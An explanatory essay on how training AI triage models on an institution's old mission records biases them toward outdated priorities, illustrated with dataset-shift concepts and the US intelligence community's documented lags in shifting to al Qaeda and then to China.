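# How data from an institution's past missions biases AI toward outdated priorities

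## How missions produce records and models learn from them

Institutions often train AI on records they already hold, such as a tax authority's decades of audits or an intelligence agency's intercepted messages, agents' reports and drone video. People made those records while working on particular problems, so the records reflect which cases someone chose to examine, how common each kind of case was at the time, and what the people in charge then thought important. If the institution's task later changes, a model trained on the old records can rank the new problems too low.

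An institution's mission is the set of problems it is ordered to work on in a given period, so when its priorities change, it has an old mission and a new one. Its archive is the records it made during its missions and later uses to train a model or as input to one. Researchers have measured how AI systems fail when their training data no longer fits their work, in settings including courts, health insurance and tax enforcement. Historians and official inquiries have documented intelligence agencies that were slow to shift from one threat to the next. There is little public evidence connecting the two, such as an agency's own model misranking threats because of an old archive, and most claims about that case are inference.

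### From priorities to records

Intelligence agencies are a good first example because they write down their priorities. The standard description of their work is the intelligence cycle, a loop that two staff members of a US Army college introduced in 1948. Critics point out that real intelligence work is much messier than this idealised loop, but the cycle shows where the records come from.

*How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's official public account, divides the intelligence cycle into six steps. First, the president, the National Security Council and other departments decide which issues matter, and these requirements guide what the 18 member organisations collect. The organisations then collect information from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and public material. In processing, staff decode and translate this material and put it into a form that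 computers can store and search. Analysts then assess it and write finished reports, and they ask for more collection where they notice a gap. The agencies disseminate the reports to policymakers, whose further questions restart the cycle. Evaluation runs alongside all the other steps, as feedback from policymakers helps the agencies adjust what they produce.

Old work influences new missions from the planning stage, when planners begin with "an awareness of what has previously been collected". This is sensible because it avoids collecting the same information twice, but it also means that plans for a new subject start from holdings on older ones.

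The requirements step is based on a formal list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. A National Security Agency staff article from the framework's launch, published in The Intercept's *The Matrix is Here…Original NIPF Version, Not “Reloaded”* (2018), describes it as a matrix that plots a ranked list of intelligence topics against target countries and organisations around the world and is reviewed every six months. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes the framework as "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence.

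The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which leads the 18 organisations, set out the rules in a January 2021 directive, the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. Only the director may change the list, whether on their instruction, after a routine review, or at short notice when something new comes up. Officials can also propose "areas for de-emphasis". Collection requests and analysis programmes carry common codes from the framework, and the agencies consider the priorities when dividing their money and staff. A central library stores reports the agencies have circulated, so that ODNI can check how well they have responded to the list.

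Because of these rules, the records reflect the priorities in force when they were made. Topics near the top of the matrix get more collectors and analysts, so they produce far more reports than topics near the bottom. A new matrix changes future collection but leaves existing reports as they were, and the directive has no provision for relabelling them when a topic rises or falls in priority.

The matrix is classified, but the annual threat assessment that the agencies present to Congress gives a rough idea of how topics rise and fall. Global Relay's *Lethal drugs the focus of Annual Threat Assessment from US Intelligence* reports that the 2025 edition led with drug cartels, apparently for the first time in nearly 20 years, and dropped climate change. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Director Tulsi Gabbard explained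 that the agencies took the 2026 edition's order of subjects from the president's National Security Strategy, with threats to the US homeland first. A government can reorder its concerns in a year, but the make-up of an archive changes slowly because the records build up over decades.

### What a triage model learns

Agencies turn to AI partly because they collect more than people can read. *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age* (Weinbaum and Shanahan, 2018) described the practice of storing data in bulk in the hope that it will eventually contain everything analysts need to find. Shanahan, then an Air Force general, led Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to automate work that analysts could no longer keep up with, beginning with drone video. Agencies can also use a triage model, which scores incoming items so that people look at the highest-scored ones first.

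A hypothetical intelligence agency has focused on countering terrorism for many years. Each day it receives more reports than its analysts can open, and most are irrelevant to its work. Its government then tells it to make countering espionage by foreign states its top priority. The agency decides to train a model to triage the reports, but the only records it can train on are from its years of counterterrorism work.

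Every report that reaches this agency belongs to one of three classes: irrelevant, terrorism (the old mission) or state espionage (the new one). Each stored report is a training example, and its label is the class an analyst once gave it. During training, the model scores each class for a stored report, and software compares those scores with the analyst's label. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the labelled class would score higher on a second try. After many rounds, the model has learned which words, names and patterns went with which label. If analysts labelled reports mentioning certain chemicals and a rented garage as terrorism often enough, the model will learn to do the same without anyone writing a rule.

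The scores for one report are usually probabilities that add up to one. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) note in *Shift Happens* that a human expert can use these probabilities to decide what to do, or a second program can combine them with how serious each kind of mistake would be. In the invented agency, the scores set the order of a reading queue, which analysts read from the top and don't finish by the end of the day.

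The base rate of a class, also called its prior, is how common that class is among all reports. A model learns base rates from its training data. If the archive contains many terrorism reports and few espionage ones, a report that could be either will tend to score higher for terrorism. This is reasonable as long as the mix stays the same, because most such reports were about terrorism. But an analyst cannot tell from the score how much of it comes from the report itself and how much from the mix of reports in the archive.

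A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the reports it scores at 20 per cent for espionage, about one in five should turn out to be espionage. A badly calibrated model can still rank reports correctly, for instance if all its scores are too high by the same amount. But the invented agency puts espionage and terrorism reports in one queue. If only the espionage scores are too low, the espionage reports can stay in the right order among themselves and still fall below the terrorism reports.

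### Facts, frequencies and values

One report in that queue describes a small trading company that has asked a manufacturer for a price on precision sensors and wants them delivered through a third country. The model gives the report a low espionage score, which puts it far down the list. The archive could have made that score too low in several ways.

A model trained on an institution's past records could be out of date about facts. For example, when the institution focused on terrorism, a certain type of company may have bought parts for a bomb-making network. That network has since collapsed, and a foreign intelligence service now buys technology through the same type of company, so the same evidence supports a different conclusion.

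Or the facts about each group may still hold while their relative frequencies have changed. Terrorists and foreign services have both always used such companies, and each group's purchases look the same as before. But foreign services now make most of the purchases, and the model's estimates still reflect the old proportions.

The archive can also reflect outdated values, even if every fact and frequency in it is still correct. The report is still more likely to concern terrorism than espionage, but the government now cares more about finding the espionage case. The priority weight is the value an institution places on finding an item of a given class, separate from how likely the item is to belong to that class. Counting reports can't reveal this weight, so someone with authority has to set it, and someone has to enter it into the system.

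Statisticians have names for the changes in facts and frequencies. They speak of dataset shift when the statistical relationship between inputs and labels, taken as a whole, differs between the training data and the situation in which people use the model. Classical methods for learning from labelled examples assume that no such change takes place, and as Heiser and colleagues observe, that assumption fails more often than not. The main varieties are these:

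- Label shift means that the classes change in frequency while the items within each class look the same as before, as happens when doctors take a diagnostic model built on one country's patients to another country where the subtypes of the disease occur in different proportions.
- Covariate shift means that the inputs change in frequency while the link from input to correct answer stays the same, as happens when a mail-sorting machine that learned mostly from printed addresses starts to receive mostly handwritten ones.
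- Concept shift means that the link from input to correct answer itself changes, as happens when a card payment to a foreign shop at three in the morning stops being a good sign of theft because customers have taken to buying online.

(Usage varies. Heiser and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift" and keep "concept shift" for a narrower set of cases, in which either the mix of inputs or the mix of classes stays constant.)

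Someone who knows the new label proportions can correct a model's scores for label shift without retraining it. Concept shift is much harder to repair, because nobody can tell from the old data how the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

In the sensor report, the outdated fact is a case of concept shift and the outdated frequencies are a case of label shift. The outdated value is neither, as long as the labels describe what a report is about. But many archives use labels such as "escalated by an analyst", which combine the judgement that a report is likely to be real with the judgement that it is worth a superior's time. If the agency trains on such labels, a change in its values changes the correct label for an identical report, which looks just like concept shift in the data. The choice of label, which may have been a matter of office routine twenty years ago, therefore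 determines whether an agency can update its values without changing anything else.

A change of mission also rarely stays within one category. When a president signs a new list of priorities, only the values change at first, and the number of spies stays the same. Within months, collectors move to the new subject and more espionage reports come in, so the frequencies in the agency's queue change too. Many of those reports will come from places and sources that the archive hardly covers.

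### "Legacy data" in the US military

By 2020, US defence officials were publicly discussing the condition of their archives, which they called "legacy data". Breaking Defense's *AI's Data Hunger Will Drive Intelligence Collection* describes one such discussion at an industry conference on AI. David Spirk, who had just become the Defense Department's chief data officer, gave the example of Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He said the US had gathered vast amounts of data there to meet urgent tactical needs, but nobody had systematically archived or curated it for machine learning. The turning point, he said, would come when collection requirements were written "for the production of training-quality datasets" instead of for a tactical operation. Spirk, a former Marine intelligence specialist who had served in Afghanistan, was not sure that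 the military had fully reached that point.

Captain Michael Kanaan, an Air Force intelligence officer who ran a joint AI programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that the old material was worth cleaning up. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that an agency could spend a great deal of time and money on low-quality data that no longer reflects how it does analysis. Kanaan preferred to digitise current work so that it yields good training data from now on. Brian Drake, the Defense Intelligence Agency's head of AI, wanted to keep an untouched copy of everything, since nobody knows what will prove valuable later.

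Most of this complaint was about poor catalogues, inconsistent formats, and video that no algorithm could use without costly preparation. Fixing these problems would not correct outdated priorities, because a clean file of Central Command reports would still be about Central Command's wars. Kanaan's remark about changed methods of analysis comes closest to the problem of an old mission, because labels made under an earlier method may differ from those an analyst would give now. The two men's remarks show that officials knew why the data existed and saw that its original purpose limited its later use, but neither man described a model that had ranked a new threat too low.

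The official tone has since changed. A strategy memo of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" among America's advantages. The department gave its components 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, ordered parallel treatment for intelligence data, and allowed seven days to justify refusing any request from its central AI office. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the purpose is to make the data centrally available for AI training and analysis, which had already been the department's goal for four years. Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that too much of the data was "stranded" in separate programs and databases (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient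 AI Development*).

For some purposes, Hegseth is surely right about the advantage. Twenty years of drone video can teach a model to recognise a truck, and a truck looks much the same whatever the mission. The case is weaker for models used to select which reports deserve attention. Much of that period was spent on what Weinbaum and Shanahan called "16 years of continuous counterterrorism and counterinsurgency operations". They thought these operations had left the intelligence agencies with a uniquely experienced workforce but also a number of disadvantages.

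The same memo requires the ability to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Its stated reason is that the Department of War "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The memo sets no limit on the age of the records those models may use.

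## How intelligence agencies lagged two changes of mission

The Department of War wants to reuse two decades of records from agencies that have changed missions twice since the end of the Cold War. The agencies turned from the Soviet Union to terrorism, and later from terrorism to China, and official inquiries judged them slow both times. Neither case involved a machine-learning model that ranked threats, so the inquiries are evidence about people, budgets and filing systems. But they show in unusual detail how an old mission can keep shaping an agency's work after its leaders announce a new one.

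Two inquiries examined the intelligence agencies' shift in focus to terrorism. The House and Senate intelligence committees began a Joint Inquiry in February 2002, and its staff reviewed almost 500,000 pages of documents. The independent 9/11 Commission published its report in July 2004.

### From the Soviet Union to al Qaeda

The CIA spent its first four decades on the Cold War. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, the steady focus on one or two adversaries let analysts spend years on basic research, so even their short papers rested on deep knowledge. When the Cold War ended, this investment in research "could not easily be reallocated to new enemies". Technology that had let the US look into closed Soviet territory was of limited use for finding individual terrorists. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was used to rigid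 and predictable military networks, while terrorists bought off-the-shelf devices and encryption.

The agencies' formal priorities did change. Before the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the agencies worked from a 1995 presidential directive, PDD-35, which sorted topics into tiers. It ranked terrorism below only support for troops in the field and a small number of threatening states. In August 1998, al Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa. George Tenet, who led the CIA and the other intelligence agencies as Director of Central Intelligence, then moved al Qaeda's leader, Usama Bin Ladin, to Tier 0, the highest tier.

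But according to the Joint Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions*, officials never downgraded any of the lower Tier 1 topics as terrorism grew more urgent, although the directive called for a yearly review. By September 2001 the NSA had about 1,500 formal requirements, which it had broken down into almost 200,000 specific things its customers wanted to know. Its director, Michael Hayden, testified that terrorism was the agency's number one priority, and then that "we had about five number one priorities".

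Hayden also said that he had tried to shift about $200 million, within a fixed budget, towards intercepting modern communications. Only about a third of that shift lasted, because officials who had no objection to the new mission still relied on products from the NSA's older collection to do their own work.

The agencies also lacked people with the right skills. The NSA had few Arabic linguists, and most of them also worked on other targets in the region. Untranslated intercepts piled up at the FBI. Hiring could not fix this quickly, because all US colleges and universities together awarded only six undergraduate degrees in Arabic in 2002. The CIA's clandestine service, which recruits spies, hired only 25 new officers in 1995, and new officers needed five to seven years to reach full performance. The service tended to hire people who resembled its existing officers, who were suited to traditional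 espionage but poorly placed to get inside a terrorist network. In 2004, Tenet told the 9/11 Commission he thought the service was still at least five years from being fully ready for counterterrorism.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had only three analysts working full time on al Qaeda between 1998 and 2000, and five from 2000 until the September 11 attacks. Counts vary with the definition, and the CIA had great difficulty working them out. Its own figure for 1999 was seventeen, including eight from outside the Center. The FBI had one strategic analyst on al Qaeda. It had named national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority in 1998, but two years later it still had twice as many agents working on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism. The Bureau judged its staff largely by arrests, indictments and convictions, which a long terrorism investigation might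 not produce.

In July 2001 the Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessments. The center struggled to find the branch's analysts, who numbered about ten. The branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

### The financier

The agencies' formal description of Bin Ladin also fell behind what some of their staff knew. They first noticed him in the early 1990s as a financier of terrorism. In January 1996 the Counterterrorist Center created a unit to follow him, and the unit's officers quickly concluded that he was more than a financier. Over the next year or so the agencies received new intelligence that he ran his own group, with its own commanders and list of targets.

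A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' formal joint judgement on a subject, and it gets attention across the government and in Congress. The July 1995 estimate on terrorism was good. It predicted attacks inside the United States by loose groups of individuals and listed Wall Street, the White House and civil aviation among the weak points. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) recounts that the agencies updated the estimate in 1997 but left out the new intelligence. The update's summary mentioned Bin Ladin once, as a "terrorist financier", and the rest of its six pages had two more sentences about him and did not mention al Qaeda. The agencies completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the September 11 attacks.

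John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, told the Commission that the Center's other output far outweighed anything a new estimate could have contained. Between 1998 and 2001 analysts wrote papers on Bin Ladin's political philosophy and his command of a global network, as well as many short articles for senior officials' morning briefings, including "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US" in August 2001. But McLaughlin conceded that most of the Center's 30 to 40 analysts dealt with collection issues. Nobody had produced a full account of Bin Ladin's strategy or an authoritative judgement of the scale of the threat, and in September 2001 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, was still asking whether al Qaeda was "a big deal".

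Several months before the September 11 attacks, the Counterterrorist Center's head of analysis until 1999 wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism. He argued that such attacks were neither most of the terrorism the United States was likely to face nor most of the harm terrorism would cause. This fit the history, since al Qaeda and its affiliates had until then killed fewer than 50 Americans. But past frequencies were a poor guide to a rare attack of a new size.

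Past hijackings misled analysts in a similar way. In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office considered whether Bin Ladin might try a "suicide hijacking operation" and judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. That reasoning was sound for the hijackers of earlier decades. The military command responsible for North American air defence considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. Planners dropped it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

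Accurate labels could also misdirect attention. The agencies had known of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, since 1995, when they connected him to a plot in the Philippines that included the idea of crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. After a US grand jury indicted him in January 1996, the agencies treated him as a rendition target, a fugitive to find abroad and bring to trial. The label was useful for catching him, but the Joint Inquiry found that it led the agencies to concentrate on where he was and give less attention to what he was doing or how senior he had become in al Qaeda. In June 2001, a report described him recruiting people to travel to the United States and meet colleagues already there. Staff at the Counterterrorist Center doubted that the man in the report was him.

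The agencies might have done better by using a method for avoiding surprise attacks that they had developed after Pearl Harbor and refined mainly against the Soviet Union. Analysts think through how an enemy might attack and list the signs that would come first. Collectors then look for those signs, while others work on defences or earlier warning. The 9/11 Commission found little evidence that anyone regularly did this for al Qaeda, except for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

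The Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. It therefore did not list warning signs, such as suspected terrorists training to fly large jets, and collectors were not told to look for them. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that possible terrorists were taking aviation training in Arizona. The next month officers in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight-school student whose behaviour had alarmed the staff. Tenet received a briefing about the arrest, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the government's warnings. In this respect the agencies had given up too much of the old mission. They kept its targets and customers but stopped using its best method, which was to list the warning signs of an attack and have collectors look for them.

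### "We are at war"

On 4 December 1998 Tenet sent a memo about Bin Ladin to several CIA officials and to his deputy for managing the wider intelligence community. "We are at war," he wrote. "I want no resources or people spared in this effort". The Commission concluded that the memo had "little overall effect" on mobilising the CIA or the other agencies.

The reasons were partly mundane. The deputy faxed the memo to the heads of the major agencies, and only a handful of people received it. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, then the NSA's director, thought it applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that the memo was meant for everyone else. The head of counterterrorism at the FBI testified that he had not specifically known of it. When Clarke visited FBI field offices in 2000 to ask what they were doing about al Qaeda, he said he got "sort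 of blank looks".

No large transfer of staff followed the memo, the alerts around the millennium, or the bombing of the USS Cole in October 2000. But in early 1999, a few months after the memo, the agencies reassigned more than 800 analysts to support NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Tenet rightly cited this figure as an example of the competing demands on him. It also suggests that the agencies were still willing to move staff for a conventional air war in a way they were not for al Qaeda.

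Much of Tenet's defence holds up. He told the Joint Inquiry that he had asked for more money every year and had been short by $900 million to $1 billion annually. When he declared war on al Qaeda, the agencies were in their fifth year of round-the-clock support for air patrols over Iraq and had just had to answer for failing to foresee nuclear tests by India and Pakistan. In 1999 the CIA produced a new operational plan against al Qaeda and briefed it to the NSA and FBI. Tenet and his head of operations told the 9/11 Commission that they did have a strategy, which was to rebuild the whole CIA. The Counterterrorist Center's budget had not been cut deeply, but other parts of the agency had, and the Center depended on them for stations, officers and sources overseas.

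Tenet was also responsible for agencies he did not control. Former Senator Warren Rudman estimated that the Defense Department held about 85 per cent of the intelligence budget, and Tenet could not make the FBI or the NSA move people. But he could have moved more of his own people, and he conceded in 2002 that he wished he had put 500 more on the problem sooner. Some officials also pointed out to the Commission that rebuilding everything at once meant the top priority might not get the most support. The 1999 plan had the same weakness as PDD-35, since it did not downgrade anything else.

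### Other explanations

Outdated priorities are only one explanation for the agencies' lag, and the inquiries gave several others. The simplest is budget cuts. National intelligence spending fell from 1990 to 1996 and stayed roughly flat until 2000. But cuts don't fully explain the lag, because counterterrorism didn't shrink with everything else. The Joint Inquiry found that counterterrorism spending at least doubled at most agencies while spending on other issues generally fell or held steady, so the budget did follow the new mission to a considerable extent.

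The shortage made old commitments harder to escape, because an agency with a flat budget can add a mission only by taking money from others. Congress provided large emergency sums for counterterrorism between 1998 and 2001, and the agencies kept asking for more because moving the work into their regular budgets would have required substantial cuts to other programmes. But emergency money runs out, so managers could not easily use it to hire and train career staff. The shortage and the old priorities therefore reinforced each other, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the delay.

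Poor information sharing explains some of the failures better than outdated priorities do. In March 2000 a CIA cable reported that Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles in January. The sender had labelled it "information only", and Tenet testified that nobody at headquarters read it. The people who missed it worked at the Counterterrorist Center, whose entire mission was terrorism. They had too many cables and sorted them by whether the sender had marked them for action. The NSA could have found al Hazmi's full name by searching its own database, but it saw its job as answering requests, and nobody requested the search. The FBI's computer system was so unreliable that many agents did without it, and the agent in Phoenix had no dependable way to learn that colleagues elsewhere had already worried about Middle Eastern men taking flying lessons.

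Secrecy also made sharing harder, and some of it came from the old mission. The CIA had feared Soviet spies in its own ranks for decades, and in the early 1990s it found one, Aldrich Ames, whose betrayals led to the deaths of a number of its agents. The agency divided information into compartments to protect it from a skilled adversary, and some of these habits carried over to work on al Qaeda. In 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration offered the Counterterrorist Center the help of nearly two dozen analysts in return for more information, but the Center declined because it was worried about its sources and methods. Military planning documents on al Qaeda were carried in a red ziplock package that many generals and admirals lacked the clearance to open. Other barriers had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. The limits on domestic intelligence came from Congress's reaction to FBI and CIA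 abuses in the 1970s, and FBI staff failed to get a warrant for Moussaoui's belongings partly because they misunderstood the law.

Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the few reports that mattered, and the 9/11 Commission opened its chapter with a warning about this. Clarke testified that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of reports, and probably hundreds of thousands. The Joint Inquiry found no intelligence that identified the time, place or nature of the attacks. The Commission also doubted that putting al Hazmi and his companion on a watchlist would by itself have stopped the plot.

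Hindsight is a strong objection to any claim that an analyst should have spotted a particular cable, but a weaker one to the evidence on priorities, which doesn't depend on knowing what happened in 2001. The 1997 update omitted intelligence that the agencies already had. Tenet issued his order in 1998, and anyone could have compared it with the staffing figures in 1999.

The delay also disappeared for a few weeks. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. Information then reached local police and airport managers who had never seen it before, and even the FBI shared what it knew. The agencies had the same staff and rules as before, but they managed this because the threat was on the evening news and everyone was already nervous about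 the millennium, and they relaxed afterwards. Inherited structures clearly slowed the government down, but a fast response was still possible.

### From counterterrorism to China

After the attacks, money and people poured into counterterrorism. By the end of the next decade, some members of Congress thought the agencies had shifted too far toward it. *The China Deep Dive*, the House Intelligence Committee's 2020 review of how well the agencies covered China, took more than a year. Committee staff interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours, examined thousands of analytic assessments, visited facilities run by more than a dozen agencies, and asked the officials who receive intelligence what they thought of it. They assessed each step of the intelligence cycle, from planning to evaluation.

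The committee's central finding was that the agencies had "not sufficiently adapted" to a world shaped by China's rise and by threats such as disease and climate change. It partly blamed "a prolonged overweighting of American intelligence resources towards counterterrorism". It argued that the agencies had treated traditional intelligence work as secondary for nearly two decades and had never recovered from their inattention to strategic threats in the 1990s.

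The public version gives much less detail to support this than the 9/11 inquiries did. It contains 23 findings and 36 recommendations, but over 100 more recommendations are classified, and censors blacked out parts of many of the published ones. One finding concerns the mechanisms for ranking intelligence requirements and singles out decision-makers outside the Defense Department, but the words describing what was wrong with the mechanisms are missing. The committee probably thought they were weak, since it also recommended some change to the frameworks for prioritising collection.

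The committee's clearer findings follow the same stages as the al Qaeda case. On requirements, it wanted a zero-based review, in which every intelligence programme would have to justify its whole budget instead of starting from last year's. On customers, it noted that the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the health agencies had not historically been among the main recipients of intelligence, though a contest with China over trade and technology concerned them directly. It asked for programmes to train a new generation of China analysts and to retrain counterterrorism officers. It also found that, outside counterterrorism, the agencies had not fully achieved the integration Congress ordered in 2004, which suggests that the reforms made after the September 11 attacks worked best for similar threats.

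The committee opened its review in May 2019 because it already believed that the agencies' ability to cover rival powers had withered, partly through long attention to terrorism and the Middle East. Its staff gathered a great deal of evidence, but the review was not a neutral test of that belief. There is also no dated document like Tenet's memo from which to measure the delay. China's importance grew over two decades, so how late the agencies were depends on when one thinks they should have noticed.

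A mistaken forecast is a serious rival explanation for the agencies' slow shift to China. The committee described a Western consensus in the 1990s and 2000s that China would become freer as it grew richer. Policymakers who believed this had less reason to ask for more intelligence on China, whatever was happening in Afghanistan. Lack of money is a weaker explanation than it was for al Qaeda, since the agencies had received billions of new dollars and could have afforded more work on China. For years, their leaders and customers had other priorities.

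The finding on pandemics calls for more caution. The committee wrote that the agencies placed too little emphasis on "soft" long-term threats, including diseases that could cause a pandemic, but it wrote this during COVID-19, when the omission was obvious. Disease had also never been a central intelligence mission, so counterterrorism alone can't explain the neglect. Agencies built to watch governments and armed groups may simply pay little attention to disease.

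### The 2026 review

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (August 2026) tempers the committee's earlier complaint about overweighting. The committee judged that the reforms Congress adopted had largely achieved their main purpose of helping to prevent another attack on the scale of 9/11, though it also credited luck, alert citizens and foreign police. Still, the years of concentration on terrorism had some benefit. An agency that neglects other work for its top priority is doing what its government asked, and it is lagging only if it continues after the priority has changed.

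The committee thought this had happened in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and disrupting foreign spies. Attention and funding peaked during the Cold War, declined in the 1990s, and fell again with the war on terror. The committee wrote that resources failed for two decades to keep pace with what rival states were doing. It called the current posture "eerily similar" to the country's counterterrorism posture before 9/11. It also complained that the system still rewards investigations, indictments and prosecutions over disrupting operations in advance. The 9/11 Commission had made nearly the same complaint about the FBI of the 1990s.

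These are judgements, and the public review has no staffing figures over time to check them against. The FBI has not ignored China. Its director testified in 2020 that it opened a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. In 2026 a former counterintelligence investigator gave the committee a similar figure as proof that the Bureau was thousands of cases behind with no hope of catching up. Both readings are possible, because the number of new cases measures an agency's workload but not whether it has enough people to handle it.

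The reforms of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to do what Tenet could not. The committee found that the director still lacks meaningful control over the agencies' budgets. It argued that full authority over them would help match money to current priorities and ensure that agencies "are not protecting legacy programs or institutional status quos". The review names no such programme, so this argument is better evidence of what the committee fears than of how much money is spent on old work. Still, the remedy proposed in 2026 addresses the same weakness that Rudman described in 2002.

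The House Intelligence Committee also warned that the agencies could again be caught unprepared. As they move substantial resources to China and Russia, and after recent staff cuts, they run "the risk of atrophying expertise" on everything else. The committee proposed a reserve corps of former officers partly for this reason, noting that Afghanistan, Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen had each suddenly become important after a period of little attention. It did not measure any loss of expertise, but the concern is reasonable because specialists take years to replace, as the CIA found in the 1990s.

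### What the agencies left in their archives

A model would not be slow for the same reasons these people were. It has no career to protect and doesn't need five years of language study. Engineers can retrain it far faster than the CIA can train an officer, and it would have read the cable marked "information only". An agency using AI to search its holdings for al Hazmi's name might well have done better than the staff did in 2000. So the human delays alone are not evidence that AI will be slow to change missions.

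These lags explain what is in the records. The archive probably holds few analytic reports on al Qaeda from before the attacks, and far more reports from after 2001 on militants than on anything the Commerce Department or the health agencies needed. These proportions are an inference from staffing and budgets, because neither the 9/11 inquiries nor the House committee published a count of stored reports by subject.

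The files contain old judgements along with facts. A developer who used past labels as correct answers would teach a model that Bin Ladin was a financier, that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was a fugitive to locate, and that the cable about al Hazmi needed no action. Officials had reasons for each of these labels at the time. A model trained only on the labels cannot discount them the way a reader who knows what happened later can.

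Some of the best knowledge never reached the archive. The Joint Inquiry found that many NSA language analysts still worked with pencil and paper and kept their own "databases" on index cards. FBI agents left sensitive material out of the Bureau's computer system because they didn't trust its security, or blocked others from seeing it. A unit of about 16 people understood al Qaeda earliest, but the estimate that carried the authority of all the agencies left out what they knew. A model that learned mainly from finished, widely circulated reports could easily learn the view in the estimate instead of theirs, though nobody has publicly tested this.

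## What gets recorded, and how rankings shape the next records

An archive contains only what somebody collected, opened and labelled. The old mission influences all three steps, so the archive is a filtered sample of the world. For any one kind of item, the relationship is:

share of the archive ∝ share of the world × P(collected) × P(examined, if collected) × P(labelled, if examined)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the results still need rescaling so that the shares add up to one. In an institution with a mission, the three probabilities usually vary from one kind of item to another. If they didn't, they would cancel out, and the archive would be smaller than the world but contain each kind of item in the same proportion.

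The probabilities multiply, so moderate preferences at each step can produce a very lopsided archive. Suppose that 1,000 messages about terrorism and 1,000 about state espionage come within reach of the invented intelligence agency during its counterterrorism years. With made-up but plausible rates, the outcome might look like this:

| | Terrorism | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 1,000 | 1,000 |
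| Collected | 600 | 200 |
| Examined | 300 | 20 |
| Labelled correctly | 270 | 9 |

Terrorism and espionage were equally common in the world, but the archive ends up with 30 labelled terrorism reports for every labelled espionage report. This happens even though no single step favours terrorism by more than five to one.

### The three filters

Collection is the hardest filter to notice afterwards, because messages the agency never collected leave no trace in its files. People outside the institution can also control what gets collected. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues that used synthetic crime data for Bogotá. The models predicted fewer crime hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate there.

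Examination matters even when an institution already holds the item. A tax authority has a copy of every return, but it learns how much a taxpayer underpaid only through an audit. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives this example, along with restaurant inspections, which are how a city learns about food safety violations.

When people label what they have opened, they use the categories in use at the time. In the table, analysts opened 20 espionage reports but recognised only nine because they were looking for terrorists. But some labelling errors do little harm. Semsar and colleagues summarise a simulation in which the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham altered crime records to mimic officers upgrading or downgrading offences. Upgrading noticeably affected a crime model's estimates once it reached 10 per cent, while downgrading had to be more extensive to have a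 noticeable effect.

How the filters distort a model depends on what guided people's choices. If they chose items only by visible features, such as language or country of origin, the result is covariate shift, and the link between input and correct answer stays the same. If their choices depended only on an item's true class, the result is label shift. But people often choose for reasons that are never recorded, such as a phone call from a colleague. In that case, the archive can contain a link between input and answer that doesn't exist outside it.

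### When nobody looked

Selective labels are labels that exist only for the cases an earlier decision caused someone to examine. Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem since at least the 1970s, which arises because doctors do not give every patient the definitive test for a disease. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes selective labels in machine learning. The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned for trial.

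*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never come into being. The detained defendant never had a chance to miss the court date, so that label never existed. An unopened intelligence report about espionage is about espionage whether or not anyone reads it, so an agency can still recover many of its missing labels by reading the reports it skipped.

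The problem gets worse if a database records cases nobody examined as negatives. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true label and Z is 1 if someone selected the case and 0 if not. Every unselected case is therefore recorded as 0, the same as a true negative.

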